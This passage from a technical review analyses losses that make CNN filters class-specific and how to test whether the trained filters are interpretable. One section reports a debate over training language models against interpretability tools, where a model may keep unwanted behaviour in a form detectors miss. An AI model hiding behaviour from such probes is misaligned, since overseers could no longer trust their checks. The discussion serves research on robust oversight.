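Small differences in accuracy are less trustworthy when they come from few random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the pictures). Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks per setting and report an accuracy of 51.57 ± 0.18% for the ordinary ResNet18. If the ± is a 95% confidence interval, like the error bars in their figures, single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.18 / 1.96 × √20 = 0.4 points, so two runs of the same method could differ by a point. Liang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues give one accuracy per setting with no spread,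 so the gated networks' gains of 0.2 and 0.7 points may be due to chance, though losses of five points or more averaged over 20 runs are too large for that.

This leaves the term itself as the most likely cause of the conflict on CIFAR-10. The selectivity reward acts on every filter at every step without assigning classes, whereas the gate assigns each filter to a class and was active in only one epoch out of three. The gate may also have made the filters less specific than the reward did, which would reduce the loss of accuracy. The two papers measure specificity differently, so their results can't show whether it did.

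### How many filters each class gets

Liang and colleagues report the density of the gate matrix, which is the average of all its entries. Multiplying the density by the number of entries gives the sum of the gates, and dividing by the number of classes gives the average amount of filter open to each class:

ImageNet: 0.0016 × 1,000 classes × 512 filters ≈ 819, or 0.8 filters per class

CIFAR-10: 0.1 × 10 classes × 64 filters = 64, or 6.4 filters per class

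In the six-animal experiment, ResNet152 had 2,048 filters. Each filter's largest gate is 1, so the gates summed to at least 2,048, an average of at least 341 filters per class. Accuracy fell only on ImageNet, where each class had less than one filter on average. This is consistent with a shortage of filters causing the drop, though the three experiments also differ in network and dataset.

The gates sum to 819, so no more than about 819 of them can be fully open. At least about 180 of the 1,000 classes therefore had only partly open gates or no open gates.

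The layer wasn't too small to tell 1,000 classes apart. Ten filters that are either on or off have 1,024 possible patterns, enough to give every class its own. But each of those filters would have to respond to about half the classes. The shortage comes from asking filters to be specific, and a simple formula shows the trade-off:

filters per class = number of filters × classes per filter / number of classes

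Giving each ImageNet class 6.4 filters, as on CIFAR-10, would mean assigning each filter in a 512-filter layer to an average of 12.5 classes. With only one class per filter, the layer would need 6,400 filters, and the number of weights from it to the class scores would rise from 512,000 to 6.4 million. Sharing filters between classes may be less of a compromise than it seems, because a filter that responds equally to 12 or 13 of the 1,000 classes still has a selectivity index of about 0.98.

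A loose bound on the gates doesn't guarantee that much sharing, as the ImageNet network showed, so anyone who wants several classes to share filters should track the sum of the gates during training.

Early layers have even fewer filters per class. In ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, the first layers have only 0.3 per class and the last ones 2.6. But a shortage of filters doesn't explain all the accuracy lost to the selectivity reward. Applying the reward to the last three layers of ResNet20 also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, although each of those layers has 64 filters, or 6.4 per class.

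Extra filters also don't guarantee a good result when there are many classes, as PICNN's losses on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet showed. Similar classes may be harder to separate when each has to use its own filters, however many filters there are.

### Estimating class means from small batches

Terms based on class means have another problem when there are many classes. A minibatch of 256 pictures averages about 26 pictures per class with ten classes, 1.28 with 200 classes and 0.26 with ImageNet's 1,000. Most ImageNet classes are therefore missing from any one batch, and the mean for a class that does appear usually comes from a single picture.

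This noise makes filters look selective when they aren't. The last column of the table below shows the average index that a batch would give for a filter with no preference, whose true index is 0. The values assume that the filter's activation averages 1 in every class and varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 0.5, and they exclude missing classes.

| Pictures in batch | Classes | Pictures per class | Chance that a class is missing | Estimated index |
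|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 10 | 25.6 | Almost 0 | 0.08 |
| 256 | 200 | 1.28 | 28% | 0.38 |
| 256 | 1,000 | 0.26 | 77% | 0.41 |
| 4,096 | 200 | 20.5 | Almost 0 | 0.13 |

The estimate is too high because the index uses the highest class mean, and the highest of many noisy values is usually inflated by chance. If the code assigns missing classes a mean of zero, the estimate for 1,000 classes rises to about 0.83. The last row uses the batch size that Leavitt and Morcos used for Tiny ImageNet, which avoids most of the problem but needs much more memory.

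With 1,000 classes, a reward also often strengthens a filter's response to the wrong class. For example, 77% of batches contain no cats. In those batches, a filter that responds most strongly to cats has its highest mean response for some other class, and the reward strengthens that response instead.

A running average reduces both problems. For each filter, the program stores a mean for every class and updates it whenever the class appears:

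new mean = 0.9 × stored mean + 0.1 × mean in this batch

If the stored mean for cats is 2 and a batch with one cat gives 6, the new mean is 2.4. Over time, this averaging reduces the random variation to less than a quarter of that in a single batch. The stored means also show which class the filter responds to most strongly, even if that class is missing from the batch.

The drawback is that stored means come from older versions of the filter. An ImageNet class appears in about one batch in four, so ten appearances span more than 40 updates. Gradients also pass only through the newest pictures, which make up a tenth of the average, so the gradient is ten times weaker unless the designer increases the term's weight. Zhang and colleagues use a similar approximation in the part loss. They estimate its sums over all training maps from a subset, update the estimates as more maps arrive, and treat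 the main sum as constant when computing the gradient.

Another option is a class-balanced batch, which contains the same number of pictures from each of a few classes. With 32 classes and eight pictures of each, every class mean averages over eight pictures instead of one. But each ImageNet class then appears in only 3% of batches instead of 23%, so the filter's preferred class is missing even more often. A selectivity reward therefore works better when balanced batches are combined with running averages. Balanced batches may also disturb batch normalisation, because the activations in a batch of 32 classes can differ from those in the whole dataset. With ten classes, ordinary batches of 256 are good enough.

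### How strongly the term should count

The weights in different papers aren't comparable, because the terms have different scales. Even for a single term, Mutual-Channel Loss, the weight was 300 times larger in networks with random starting weights than in pretrained ones. It is more informative to compare the two gradients:

relative push = weight × size of the added term's gradient / size of the cross-entropy gradient

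This ratio tends to grow during training, because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the network's predictions improve. The size of its gradient with respect to the correct class's score falls from 0.33 when that class has a probability of 0.67 to 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. If the added term's gradient on the same score stays at 0.02, it is 6% as large as the cross-entropy gradient at first and twice as large later. A weight that seems small enough in the first few epochs can therefore let the added term dominate near the end.

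Zhang and colleagues adjust the weight during training. In the 2018 version, the weight for each filter is 5 × 10⁻⁶ times the average peak of its feature maps. An average peak of 40 gives a weight of 0.0002, and a peak of 900 gives 0.0045. Because the part loss rewards high peaks, this rule could create a feedback loop in which a filter's stronger response increases its weight, which strengthens the response further. In the extended version, they also make the weight inversely proportional to the epoch number. If the peaks stayed constant over 100 epochs, the first ten would supply 56% of the total weight. They don't compare the two schedules, so it isn't clear how much the change helped.

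To choose the weight, the designer can first train several ordinary networks to measure how much accuracy varies between seeds. They can then start with a very small weight and increase it in steps until accuracy falls by more than this variation or the filters are specific enough. For the selectivity reward, the search should start well below 0.1, the smallest value that Leavitt and Morcos tested.

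Choosing which epoch's network to keep can hide the term's effect. Leavitt and Morcos kept the weights from the epoch with the highest validation accuracy, which is a fair way to compare accuracy. But if specialisation gradually lowers accuracy, that epoch tends to be an early one, before the filters have specialised. Alternating gated and standard epochs could cause a similar problem, since accuracy may be highest just after a standard epoch. Measuring the filters in the saved network is therefore safer than relying on values from the end of training.

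### When to switch the term on

Ranadive and colleagues divided ResNet-50 into four modules, or groups of layers, and measured the selectivity index throughout ordinary training on ImageNet. The index rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch, mostly within the first 2,000 batches of 128 pictures. It then fell over the next few epochs and levelled off in the first three modules, but stayed high in the last.

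To test whether this early peak matters, the researchers penalised selectivity in the first three modules, starting the penalty at different points in training. The table shows the results at α = −20, with five runs for each of the main settings.

| When the penalty was active | Result |
|---|---|
| From epoch 0 onward | Much lower accuracy, with no recovery by epoch 60 |
| First four epochs only | Lower accuracy at first, with recovery by about epoch 20 |
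| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | Accuracy close to that of ordinary training |

The timing made little difference at α = −1, but at α = −5 starting the term at epoch 0 was worse than starting it at epoch 5. ResNet18 and ResNet34 showed the same pattern at α = −20. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that class-selective filters are critical early in training and largely unnecessary afterwards.

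The network recovered when the penalty stopped after four epochs, so early suppression did lasting damage only if it continued. The main comparisons stopped at epoch 20 and the longest at epoch 60, while ordinary training took 90 epochs, so these comparisons don't show how suppression affects final accuracy.

It is also unclear whether the damage came from the loss of selectivity or from the strength of the term. At a mean index of 0.3, a penalty with α = −20 adds 6 to the loss, almost as much as the cross-entropy of random guessing among 1,000 classes (6.9). Strong rewards for selectivity in the first four epochs were harmful too. If the term used each minibatch of 256 separately, as in the original method, most class means would have come from single pictures. The penalty would have discouraged any unusually strong response to one picture, whether or not the filter preferred its class.

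Ranadive and colleagues also switched filters off at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third modules, this lowered accuracy, relative to the network's accuracy at the time, more in early epochs than in later ones. But switching off random filters lowered it more at every stage. The last module was the exception, because switching off its selective filters did more damage than switching off random ones throughout training. This makes the last module a more natural place for class-specific filters, although it doesn't show that making them more specific would be harmless.

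They attribute the early peak to the network starting out almost linear. They found that early and late layers represented pictures similarly during the first epochs and diverged later. Late layers may therefore begin by reusing crude class detectors that the shortcuts pass up from earlier layers. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the linearity of the network.

The study suggests waiting until after the first epoch to add a term that makes filters more specific, but it doesn't test this directly. Its early rewards stopped after one or four epochs, and none began later. Leavitt and Morcos increased the reward gradually over five epochs, which helped only slightly. Their warm-up may have ended too early to show the benefit of a real delay, because it lasted about 110 updates in their ResNet18 setting and 880 in their ResNet20 setting, while a single ImageNet epoch has about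 5,000 updates with batches of 256.

The evidence from the gated networks is mixed on whether a delay is necessary. For the six animals, Liang and colleagues used only the standard path for ten epochs and then the gated path in two epochs out of three. But on CIFAR-10 they alternated the paths from the start without losing accuracy. A pretrained network has already been through the early phase of training, which may be why Zhang and colleagues could give their part loss its highest weight at the beginning.

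### Recognising failures

Several problems show up in the training record before anyone looks at the filters. In ResNet20, Leavitt and Morcos found that the mean selectivity index stopped rising steadily as α increased, because dead filters, which have an index of 0, pulled the average down. Excluding them made the relation more regular. Reviving them didn't restore accuracy, so dead filters can be a symptom of too strong a term rather than the main problem.

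Slow training is another sign that α is too extreme. Outside moderate values of α, their networks took more than one and a half times as long as usual to approach their best accuracy, or the time varied widely between runs.

Uneven predictions can also indicate a problem. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so a balanced network should predict each class about 50 times. Ranadive and colleagues checked this by averaging the counts for the five most-predicted classes. A high average shows only that the network predicts some other classes too rarely. Checking whether the filters cover every class requires listing the class with the highest mean for each filter.

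Comparing training and validation accuracy also helps identify the problem. If both fall, as they did with the early penalty, the term is preventing the network from learning the task. If only validation accuracy falls, overfitting is more likely, and weakening the term may not help.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dead filters | Some filters are zero on every picture, and the mean index stops rising as the weight increases | Lower the weight, or use an activation function that lets some negative values through |
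| Uncovered classes | Some classes aren't the preferred class of any filter, and the network rarely predicts them | Add filters, let classes share them, reserve filters for each class, or add a coverage term |
| Several filters duplicating one detector | Their activations have a correlation near 1, and switching off one of them changes almost nothing | Add a diversity term within each class's group, or reserve fewer filters for the class |
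| Falling accuracy | Training and validation accuracy both drop below those of ordinary networks by more than the variation between seeds | Lower the weight, start later, or limit the term to the last convolutional layer |
| Noisy class means | The index is much higher on minibatches than on the whole validation set | Use larger batches or running averages, with class-balanced batches if necessary |

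## Checking whether the trained filters are easier to understand

A loss term can make filters class-specific without making the network any easier to understand. Papers on class-specific filters usually call their networks interpretable, but that can mean at least four different claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter responds to its class | Count hits and false alarms on new pictures | It misses much of its class or responds to many other pictures |
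| The network relies on the filter for that class | Ablation | Accuracy on the class hardly changes, or falls just as much for every class |
| The filter shows where the object is | Compare its active region with the object's outline | It marks the background or nearly the whole picture |
| A person understands the network better | Ask people to predict what the filter or the network will do | They predict no better than people who studied an ordinary network |

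A filter can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a filter responds to every cat but has a weight of zero for every class, the network doesn't use it. If a filter responds to the sofas under the cats, removing it may stop the network from recognising cats, but its feature map marks the sofas instead of the cats.

### What a dog filter adds to the dog score

If a filter is active exactly when the network labels a picture as a dog, then saying that the network chose "dog" because its dog filter responded only repeats the prediction. Norrenbrock and colleagues raised a similar objection to hummingbird filters. The objection becomes stronger as a class-specific loss ties filters more closely to classes.

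A dog filter is informative when its activity varies between pictures with the same label. For example, two pictures may both have a dog score of 4. In one, a filter for heads contributes 3 and a filter for paws contributes 1. In the other, a filter that responds to collars contributes all 4, so the prediction would probably fail if the dog had no collar. If the dog filters were six copies of one detector, they would divide every dog score in the same way, and we couldn't use them to find this difference.

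The feature map also gives a location, but an ordinary network can provide one too. A class activation map for "dog" sums all the filters' feature maps, each multiplied by its weight for that class, and so marks the regions that raised the dog score. To be useful for finding the dog, a dog filter therefore has to locate it better than this map does, not just better than a single ordinary filter.

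### Counting hits and false alarms

Averages can hide failures like those of Gale and colleagues' butterfly unit. A more direct test is to choose an activation threshold using one set of pictures, then count hits and false alarms on another set.

A filter's hit rate and false-alarm rate should be reported separately, because the share of its responses that are correct also depends on how common its class is. Suppose a filter responds to 90% of the pictures of its class and 1% of all others. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 pictures of each of ten classes, so the filter has 900 hits and 90 false alarms, and 91% of the pictures it responds to show its class. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures of each of 1,000 classes, so the same rates give 45 hits and about 500 false alarms, and only 8% of the pictures it responds to show its class.

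Looking at the nine pictures that activate a filter most strongly, as many papers do, may reveal none of these errors. The false alarms may all activate the filter less than the strongest hits do, and missed pictures never appear among the top nine.

### Removing the plane filters

To test whether their gated ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, relied on its class-specific filters, Liang and colleagues removed every filter whose gate for planes was above 0.5. The network could no longer recognise planes. In the ordinary network, which has no gates, they removed the 10% of filters with the highest average activation for planes, and the network still recognised planes. The results were similar when they also removed the filters for a second class.

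They probably removed about the same number of filters from each network, since 10% of 64 is about six and the gated network had an average of 6.4 filters per class. But the two rules select filters differently. Training adjusts the gates according to how each filter affects the loss, so an open plane gate usually marks a filter that helps with planes. The other rule selects filters by their average activation, which can be high even for filters that don't help with planes.

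For example, filter A might have an activation of 6 on every picture and a weight of 0.1 for planes, so it adds 0.6 to every picture's plane score. Filter B might have an activation of 3 on planes and 0 on everything else, with a weight of 1, so it adds 3 to the plane score only when there is a plane. A rule based on average activation removes A and keeps B. The ordinary network may therefore have kept recognising planes partly because the rule removed the wrong filters.

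A fair comparison would use the same rule for both networks, such as

importance for planes = (mean on planes − mean on other pictures) × weight for planes

which gives 0 for A and 3 for B. It would also need a control in which the same number of randomly chosen filters is removed, and a separate accuracy for each class. The ordinary network might still do better without its most important plane filters, because it probably spreads information about planes over more of them. But this experiment can't show how large the difference would be.

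The value that replaces a filter's activation also matters. Suppose a filter has an activation of 3 on every picture and a weight of +1 for cats. The filter carries no information about the class, but setting its activation to zero lowers every cat score by 3, and the network may stop recognising cats. Replacing the activation with its average changes nothing. But if a plane filter's activation is normally zero on cars and frogs, replacing it with the average raises the plane score of every car and frog.

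Morcos and colleagues removed more and more filters from their CIFAR-10 networks, either by setting activations to zero or by replacing them with the average. Setting them to zero did significantly less damage, so they used that method in all their other experiments. Class-specific filters are inactive on most pictures, while ordinary filters often aren't, so the choice of method could favour one network over the other. Reporting results for both methods would show whether it does.

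### Whether selective filters matter in ordinary networks

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a filter's selectivity predicts how much the network depends on it by removing one unit at a time and measuring how much the loss on test pictures rose. In a simple network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to raise the loss less. This correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective filters did no more damage than removing others. Using mutual information in place of selectivity gave similar results.

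These results measure the loss of accuracy over all classes together, which may explain why they seem to conflict with the plane experiment. If removing a filter made a network misclassify every picture of one class, total accuracy would fall by at most 10 percentage points with ten equally common classes, and by at most 0.1 points with 1,000. A filter that helps slightly with every class could easily look more important. To test whether a cat filter helps the network recognize cats, researchers need to measure accuracy on cat pictures separately.

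Removing one filter at a time also underestimates the importance of filters that duplicate each other. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the results for single units, but that their experiments removing several units together suggested selectivity is mildly beneficial.

Strong dependence on a few filters isn't always desirable either. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the five that generalised best to new pictures tolerated losing filters better than the five that generalised worst. Networks that had memorised random labels were especially fragile. The gated network's dependence on its plane filters makes its predictions easier to explain, but similar dependence in an ordinary network could be a sign of overfitting. The gated network's accuracy on the test set is normal,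 which gives no reason to suspect overfitting.

### Finding the animal in the picture

Liang and colleagues tested localisation with their ResNet152 on six kinds of animals. They turned each map into a marked region and scored its overlap with the animal's outline, again as the shared area divided by the combined area. The gated network scored higher for most of the six kinds. The table gives the average scores for one of them.

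| Map | How they marked the region | Ordinary network | Gated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map of one filter | Values above a fixed level after rescaling the map | 0.257 | 0.288 |
| Feature map of one filter | Top 30% of the filter's activations over the whole test set | 0.382 | 0.467 |
| Class activation map of all filters | Top 30% of the values in the map | 0.368 | 0.403 |

The gain was largest for the feature maps of single filters, but part of it may come from the threshold, which marks the top 30% of each filter's activations across the test set. If the six animals are equally common, cat pictures contain about 17% of the positions in the test set. A filter that responds only to cats therefore marks every position where it responds, however weakly, and the marked region can cover most of a cat picture. A filter that responds equally to all six animals marks about 30% of each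 picture on average.

Marking a larger region can raise the score even if the map locates the animal no better. The pictures were crops around single animals. If an animal fills half of its crop, marking the whole crop gives a score of 0.5. Marking a random 30% of the crop gives only 0.23, because the region and the animal share 15% of the crop and together cover 65%. A useful control would therefore mark equally large regions for both filters in each picture.

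The thresholds for the other two maps aren't set over the whole test set, and those maps improved less for this animal. The class activation map is the most relevant comparison because people would otherwise use it to locate the object. It improved by 0.035, which suggests that gating helped a little, but the two networks had different layers frozen during training, so gating may not be the only cause.

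Another problem is that Liang and colleagues assigned each filter to the animal it located best, without using its gates. A filter assigned to cats by its gate could therefore count towards the score for dogs. Using the gates would have tested more directly whether a filter for a given class can locate that class.

### What adversarial pictures can and can't test

Class-specific filters might also make it easier to detect pictures altered to fool the network. In the early layers, such a picture still resembles its original class, while in the late layers it resembles the wrong class. Class-specific late filters should make this mismatch clearer. Liang and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to recognise altered pictures from the pooled activations of all the layers. The table gives its average error rate over five repetitions, in per cent. FGSM, PGD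 and CW are standard attacks that use the network's weights.

| Attack | Training pictures per class | Ordinary network | Gated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 500 | 4.76 | 4.50 |
| FGSM | 1,000 | 4.60 | 3.94 |
| FGSM | 2,000 | 4.15 | 3.84 |
| PGD | 500 | 5.03 | 4.52 |
| PGD | 1,000 | 6.20 | 3.95 |
| PGD | 2,000 | 4.08 | 3.25 |
| CW | 500 | 7.33 | 7.03 |
| CW | 1,000 | 6.76 | 6.18 |
| CW | 2,000 | 6.46 | 5.87 |

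The gated network had the lower error rate in all nine comparisons, but mostly by less than one percentage point. For PGD, the ordinary network's error rate rose from 5.03% to 6.20% when the detector had twice as many training pictures. More pictures should have helped the detector, so the rise suggests that the results are quite noisy. The nine comparisons also come from the same trained networks, so they are much weaker evidence than nine separate experiments. The paper gives no measure of spread.

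The networks differed much more in a second experiment, where attackers could see only the predicted probabilities. Attacks that changed a single pixel succeeded 14% of the time against the ordinary network and 2% against the gated one. A local search over small changes succeeded 15% and 2% of the time, respectively. All four rates are whole percentages, which would fit a test on only 100 pictures, though the paper doesn't report how many were used. Both attacks are guided by changes in the probabilities, so a network whose probabilities hardly move may withstand them and still be easy to fool for someone who knows its weights.

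Zhang and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their networks with part filters, which told birds from random pictures. They measured how much an attacker had to change a picture:

distortion = √(sum of squared changes / number of values in the picture)

A larger distortion means that the network was harder to fool. The average distortion was 20% lower for the VGG-M with part filters than for the ordinary one (0.00243 against 0.00302). It was 13% lower for VGG-S (0.00266 against 0.00305) and only 4% lower for VGG-16 (0.00280 against 0.00293). The spreads, at 0.0012 to 0.0015, are large compared with these differences, but if they describe variation between pictures, the uncertainty in the averages could be much smaller. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to their filters, which represent object parts and ignore texture.

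The two papers' results can both be true. Distortion measures how large a change it takes to fool the network, while the detection experiment measures how easily a separate classifier notices the change. A network could be easier to fool even if the changes that fool it are easier to detect. The success rates of the single-pixel and local-search attacks are closer to what distortion measures, but those attackers had less information. The tasks and training methods also differed. Neither paper's result shows that a person understands the network better, since robustness and understanding are separate properties.

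### Tests with people

Zhang and colleagues inspected the filters themselves and named the part that each one detected. This is useful for describing a network, but it doesn't test whether someone else would agree with the names or could use them to predict anything.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) describes a test that could be applied to trained filters. A participant sees nine pictures that strongly activate a unit and nine that hardly activate it, then chooses which of two new pictures activates the unit more. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks, and 76,000 of these passed their quality checks. They chose the units at random, so the results don't depend on a few units that happen to be easy to understand.

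People shown real photographs as examples answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand, and the two most recent designs did worse than GoogLeNet from 2014. Photographs also helped more than artificial pictures that an optimiser had generated to activate the unit strongly.

The 80% came from an easy version of the test, in which the two new pictures were those with the strongest and weakest activation in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder for two of the networks by choosing less extreme pictures. Accuracy fell sharply even when the pictures came from around the 99th percentile of activation, and with artificial examples it was close to chance. The units that people understood well in the easy version weren't reliably the ones they understood in the harder versions. Knowing what activates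 a filter most strongly is therefore little help in predicting how it responds to more typical pictures.

None of the nine networks had a class-specific loss, so the study doesn't show whether such a loss would make filters easier to understand, but it does give a reason not to assume so. Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether people found a unit easier to understand if its activity was concentrated in one place or if few pictures activated it. Neither property reliably predicted how well people did. Part filters are meant to have concentrated activity, and class-specific filters tend to be activated by few pictures. The relationship could still be different in a network trained to have these properties.

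The test would also need to change for class-specific filters. For a dog filter, all nine strong examples would show dogs, and the new pictures might be a dog and a truck. Participants would nearly always choose the dog, so the filter would get a near-perfect score even if they had learned only its class. If both new pictures showed dogs, participants would need to know something more specific, such as that the filter responds to floppy ears. Comparing scores on the two versions would show how much people learn about the filter beyond its class.

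Such a study should be affordable on a small network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, or around 12 cents per response. Collecting 30 responses for each of the 64 filters in ResNet20's last layer would take 1,920 responses and cost about $240 at the same rate. Testing both a gated network and an ordinary one would cost about $480.

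Replacing the participants with a program would be cheaper still. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used a program that chooses whichever new picture looks more similar to one of the strong examples. It matched human choices best in the early layers of a ResNet50, with a score of up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most class-specific losses act on late layers, where the match was worse. Klindt and colleagues also tried counting two pictures as similar if they have the same class label, but a filter that responds only to dogs would then count as perfectly understandable by definition.

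People can also find each filter easy to predict without being able to predict what the whole network will do. To test for this, one group could study example pictures with the network's labels, and another group could study the same pictures with the labels and the filters' feature maps. Both groups would then predict the network's labels for new pictures, including some it gets wrong. If the second group predicted the mistakes better, the filters would have helped.

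### When the measure becomes the training target

A score that is close to what the training term rewards is no longer independent evidence of the property it was meant to measure. Suppose the score depends on a useful property x and on a flaw in the measure y:

score = x + 3y

Gradient training changes each quantity in proportion to its slope. If the score is x + 3y, where x is the useful property, a step that raises x by 0.1 raises y by 0.3, and the score rises by 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1. Only a tenth of the improvement comes from the useful property. The score could still have been a good guide before training, if y hardly varied between ordinary networks. The true-label shortcut on the gated path was a real flaw of this kind.

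A 2026 debate about training language models centres on the same problem. The company Goodfire develops tools for understanding neural networks, and its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using them during training to control what a model learns from each example. In one illustration, a model trains on text that solves mathematics problems in the style of a pirate. Goodfire breaks the gradient into contributions from features found by a sparse autoencoder, each with a label such as "pirate speech". An algorithm would then let the model learn the mathematics but not the style.

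Critics object that training against a tool gradually makes the tool unreliable. If training penalises every unwanted thought that a detector finds, the model may keep the unwanted behaviour in a form that the detector misses. They argue that breaking up the gradient doesn't necessarily solve this, because nobody can identify and correctly label every part. Unwanted learning could move into the unlabelled or mislabelled parts.

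Goodfire acknowledges that simple versions fail in this way. If training just removes the pirate part of the gradient, the model learns another way to represent the same style. But the company reports that modified methods have avoided this problem so far. In one experiment, it used a probe (a small classifier that reads a network's activations) to detect false statements and reward the model for avoiding them. The probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the model, so training couldn't alter those activations directly. Goodfire says that the method reduced false statements over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model. These are the company's own results, and it describes the full paper as forthcoming.

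A frozen network doesn't remove the problem completely. MonoLoss also relied on one, and a classifier could still overfit to its score.

Some people defend the general idea with an analogy to human compassion. They argue that the brain rewards us partly according to what we believe about other people's feelings, even when those people are far away. The reward therefore depends on a learned model of the world, yet compassion usually persists throughout life. If the analogy holds, some ways of connecting rewards to a network's internal activity could be stable, but we can't tell from it which ones, and the defenders don't claim that Goodfire has found them.

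Goodfire also concedes that there is a "real tension" between training with these tools and using them as an independent check afterwards. It proposes training with one set of fast tools, such as sparse autoencoders, and testing with a different set, which could be slower and more thorough. The essay describes this and other solutions as hypothetical for now. It also notes that different tools may share assumptions, so both sets could have the same blind spot.

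This kind of separation is easier to arrange for image filters, because a researcher can train with the selectivity index and then test with ablation and human participants. Testing with mutual information offers less protection because, like the index, it is calculated from activations and class labels. If cats in the dataset usually sit on sofas, a filter that responds to sofas can score well on both measures as a cat filter. A network could also have filters that look perfectly class-specific but have little effect on its decisions. Ablation can detect this, unlike any score based only on the filters' responses.

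### A checklist for testing trained filters

1. Before training, choose at least one measure to keep out of the loss. Don't use it to set the weight of the term or to choose which epoch's network to keep either, since selecting the best of many networks by a score also exploits the score's flaws. Prefer a measure with different assumptions from the training term, such as ablation for a term based on class means.

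2. Match the ablations. Use the same selection rule and number of filters in the trained network and an ordinary one, and compare both with random removal. Replace activations with zero in one run and with their averages in another. Report accuracy on the filter's own class separately from the others, and repeat the test with several random seeds.

3. Test on new data. Fix each filter's class and threshold on one set of pictures, then count hits and false alarms on another. Include pictures that separate the class from its usual surroundings, such as cats outdoors and empty sofas. For localisation, give every method the same marked area and include the ordinary network's class activation map.

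4. Ask people to make predictions. Choose the filters at random, don't tell participants which network they come from, and include filters from an ordinary network with similar accuracy. Use pairs of pictures from the same class and pictures with moderate activations. Then test whether seeing the filters helps people predict the network's mistakes.
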